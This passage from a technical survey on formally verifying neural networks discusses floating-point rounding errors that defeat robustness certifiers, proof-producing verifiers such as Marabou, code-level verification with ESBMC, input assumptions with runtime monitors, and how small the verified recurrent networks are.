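Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic they make the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of the accepted images, the search found a misclassified neighbour within the certified distance. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced false certificates for 2.5% and 7.9% of the accepted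 images.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, provide further evidence that rounding seldom matters for ordinary networks. They translated 208 verification problems with known violations into C programs, and 206 of the violations still occurred. Rounding is therefore probably a minor risk when the network comes from a trusted source and the invariant has some slack, but a network from an unknown supplier needs a proof that accounts for rounding. None of these attacks involved a network with memory, where each rounding error can affect every later step.

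### Bounds that include rounding

Outward rounding is a standard fix. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its intervals always contain the exact result. In the two-decimal example, it would reject the bound 1.42, because 0.426 rounds up to 0.43, which makes the next bound 1.43, above 1.42. It would accept 1.43, because 0.429 also rounds up to 0.43 and the next bound is again 1.43.

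Xie and Alanwar use interval bounds to prove that replacing words with similar ones can't change the label a state-space model gives a text, and they rechecked most of these proofs with outward rounding. This recheck protects against rounding errors in the verifier, but the proofs still concern a network that uses real arithmetic rather than its 32-bit copy. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds also cover the deployed network if they use its precision, rounding rule and exact order of operations. If the order can change from run to run, computing the bounds in one possible order is not enough in general. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

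Murray instead calculates how far the 32-bit scores can differ from the exact ones for any permitted input. The certifier then requires a correspondingly larger lead. It rejected every certificate that the search had refuted and still took only milliseconds per image. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that performs the check is unverified Python.

The method requires activation functions that computers evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU, which excludes the sigmoid and tanh functions in the gates of LSTMs and GRUs. But one update of a vanilla recurrent ReLU network is a feedforward network, so a similar calculation could supply the δ needed for an invariant's margin.

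### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also be wrong because of a bug, and an UNSAT answer comes with no example to test. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) therefore extends Marabou to produce a proof whenever it returns UNSAT.

Their example has two ReLUs in a row, a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = ReLU(−2a), where x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. The question is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof is a tree of cases:

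- If the first ReLU is inactive, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. But it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first is active and the second is inactive, y is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, −2a is at least 0. But a is at least 1, so −2a is at most −2.

Each case ends in a contradiction between linear constraints. Where the contradiction isn't immediate, Marabou stores a list of multipliers for the network's equations. A separate checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier, adds the results and confirms that the sum violates the bounds. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist.

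Isac and colleagues tested this proof checking on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 queries, and the proofs had over 1.46 million final cases. The checker rejected 77 of these cases, from 16 queries. A more precise solver, cvc5, confirmed all 77, so Marabou's answers were right despite the errors in its proofs. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. The proofs don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, and Isac and colleagues had to switch off some of its faster techniques.

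The checker has to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement written in a theorem prover. Another limit is that the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

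Certificates suit inductive invariants well, because a certificate for the one-step check would cover all time steps. They could also help with the disputed results of RnnVerify, which relied on Marabou before Marabou could produce certificates. Rerunning RnnVerify's queries with certificates would show whether the solver made a mistake, but not whether the queries were the right ones.

### Verifying the code

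One can verify the program that runs on the device instead of adding rounding to a mathematical model. Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020) did this in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* for networks written in CUDA, a language for graphics processors. Fixed-point numbers, which cheap processors often use, have a set number of bits for the whole part and for the fraction.

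One of their examples calculates

f = ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y)

for x = 0.749 and y = 0.498, and the property is that f is at least 2.7. The exact value is 2.745. With six bits for the fraction, the processor stores multiples of 1/64, so x becomes 47/64 and y becomes 31/64. The two terms are then 1/64 and 171/64, which add up to 2.6875, and the property fails.

Sena and colleagues treat the program as a transition system whose state consists of its variables. Before unrolling the loops, their tool, ESBMC, infers an interval for each variable, using widening to finish quickly. The intervals are invariants of the code's loops, such as the loops that multiply matrices. They don't describe memory carried from one input to the next, because the tested networks had none.

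With the intervals, measuring how many neurons a set of test images exercises took 15 minutes on average instead of 25. The intervals made almost no difference in searches for misclassified images, which took about 47 hours on average for a network with only 19 neurons.

The comparison with Neurify, a verifier that ignores fixed-point effects, is harder to interpret. Neurify found ten properties of a digit classifier to be true, but ESBMC reported four of them false when it used 8 bits each for the integer and fractional parts of a number. All ten verdicts stayed the same with 16 bits for each part. If rounding had caused the differences, the added precision would probably have removed some of them, so the two tools may have checked slightly different problems.

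The later benchmark by Manino and colleagues avoids this uncertainty because the right answers are known. It contains 912 C programs, from single functions to whole networks. Eight software verifiers, each given 15 minutes per program, gave the correct answer in 11% of cases on average and a wrong one in 3%. The remaining runs were inconclusive.

Eighty of the tasks use Hopfield networks, a type of recurrent network that restores corrupted patterns. The networks keep between 4 and 64 numbers in memory and run for one to four steps. Six of the eight tools solved none of them. PeSCo solved two, and CBMC solved 36 but wrongly reported errors in another 24. The networks run for so few steps that the tasks don't test whether a tool can find an invariant.

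An earlier edition of the benchmark, released by Manino and colleagues, who help to develop ESBMC, also exposed a previously unnoticed mistake in ESBMC's implementation of k-induction. Versions from 2022 and 2023 had reported many unsafe programs as safe. The number of wrong answers then fell from 295 to zero. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no wrong answers. Proofs about the code would give the most direct guarantee, but these tools can't yet provide them for most networks.

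### Inputs outside the assumption

The one-step condition covers only inputs that satisfy the input assumption. A single input that violates the assumption can move the memory out of the invariant, and the proof then no longer applies, even if every later input satisfies the assumption.

The consequences of an input outside the permitted range depend on the network. The fading memory h′ = ReLU(0.5h + x) has permitted inputs from −3 to 3 and error states from 10 upwards. If h is 6 and an input of 20 arrives, the memory jumps to 23. If every later input is 3, it falls to 14.5, 10.25 and then 8.125. The set of values up to 9 is a safe inductive invariant, so the proof applies again after these three steps. In the doubling network, where positive inputs are forbidden, one input of 0.001 is enough to cause a permanent failure. If every later input is 0, the memory passes 1 ten steps later and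 keeps growing.

Published input assumptions are narrow compared with what can happen in use:

| Work | What the proof permits | Examples outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Jacoby and colleagues | Changes of up to 0.01 in each number of 25 fixed audio vectors | Another recording, or louder background noise |
| Xie and Alanwar | Replacing any word with one of up to eight similar words | Inserted sentences, or a paraphrase |
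| Hosseini and colleagues | Any response that the model of the environment allows | Stronger wind, or a worn motor |

An attacker can play any sound to a speaker-recognition system or give a text classifier any text. Xie and Alanwar mention attacks that work through the text a model reads beforehand, including one that corrupts Mamba's hidden state. Their proofs cover this text only in restricted forms, such as a fixed passage repeated any number of times with different word substitutions in each copy.

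For this form, a specially trained model based on minGRU classified 83.7% of documents correctly, and proofs succeeded for 72.2%. No proofs succeeded for normally trained models under word substitution. When Xie and Alanwar allowed the preceding text to be any sequence of words from a list of 8 or 64, no proofs succeeded even for the specially trained models. Making the proofs possible may also weaken memory, since the specially trained model retained no detectable trace of a document 4,096 words after processing it.

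### Checking the assumption while the network runs

The input assumption can fail, so a device can check it at every step. If the assumption sets a lower and upper bound on each input number, the check takes two comparisons per number. The device can reject a forbidden input or replace it with the nearest permitted one. Replacing it keeps the memory inside the invariant, but the network then acts on an altered input.

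The device can also check whether the memory lies in the invariant. If it still does after a forbidden input, the proof covers every later step, because it holds for any starting point in the set. This check also catches rounding errors that push the memory outside the invariant. A fixed-horizon proof can't be resumed this way, because it covers only runs that begin in an initial state.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues generally for deriving such monitors from the proof. Designers can't anticipate every situation a machine will meet, so the conditions that still matter in operation should become checks that run alongside the network. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a monitor that verifies the regions the system is about to enter and warns before the system leaves the certified set, so that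 a backup controller has time to take over.

Assumptions about the environment are harder to monitor. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025), a monitor was supposed to check whether the simulated car moved as the verified model predicted. The two differed so often that this check would have disabled the protection in most situations, so the monitor checked only whether the car's state was inside the invariant. This is a much weaker safeguard, because a car that doesn't follow the model can move from a state inside the invariant to one outside it.

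Some assumptions can't be monitored. A proof about word substitutions compares a changed text with its original, but a deployed classifier has only the text it receives. It could instead compute a new proof for each text, which would show whether similar texts get the same label, but not whether an attacker had already altered the text it received.

### The size of the verified networks

The recurrent networks with published invariants are very small:

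| Work | Largest memory | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 numbers | Up to 110 steps |
| Jacoby and colleagues | 8 numbers | A fixed horizon, mostly up to 20 steps |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 32 numbers | Unlimited time, though some of the reported proofs are doubtful |
| Xie and Alanwar | Two layers of width 64 | Any number of copies of a passage |

Networks without memory can be larger. Zhou and Tripakis verified one with 2,048 neurons, but the state in their invariant had only two numbers.

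The recurrent layers of the hybrid language model Qwen3.5-4B hold 12.6 million numbers in memory, about 390,000 times as many as the largest memory in the work of Hosseini and colleagues.

A computer could easily store a box for 12.6 million numbers, but making the bounds tight enough to prove anything is harder. In Xie and Alanwar's normally trained two-layer models, interval bounds overestimated the effect of very small input changes by factors of 508 to 178,000. Proofs succeeded at a useful rate mostly for models trained to make the bounds tight.
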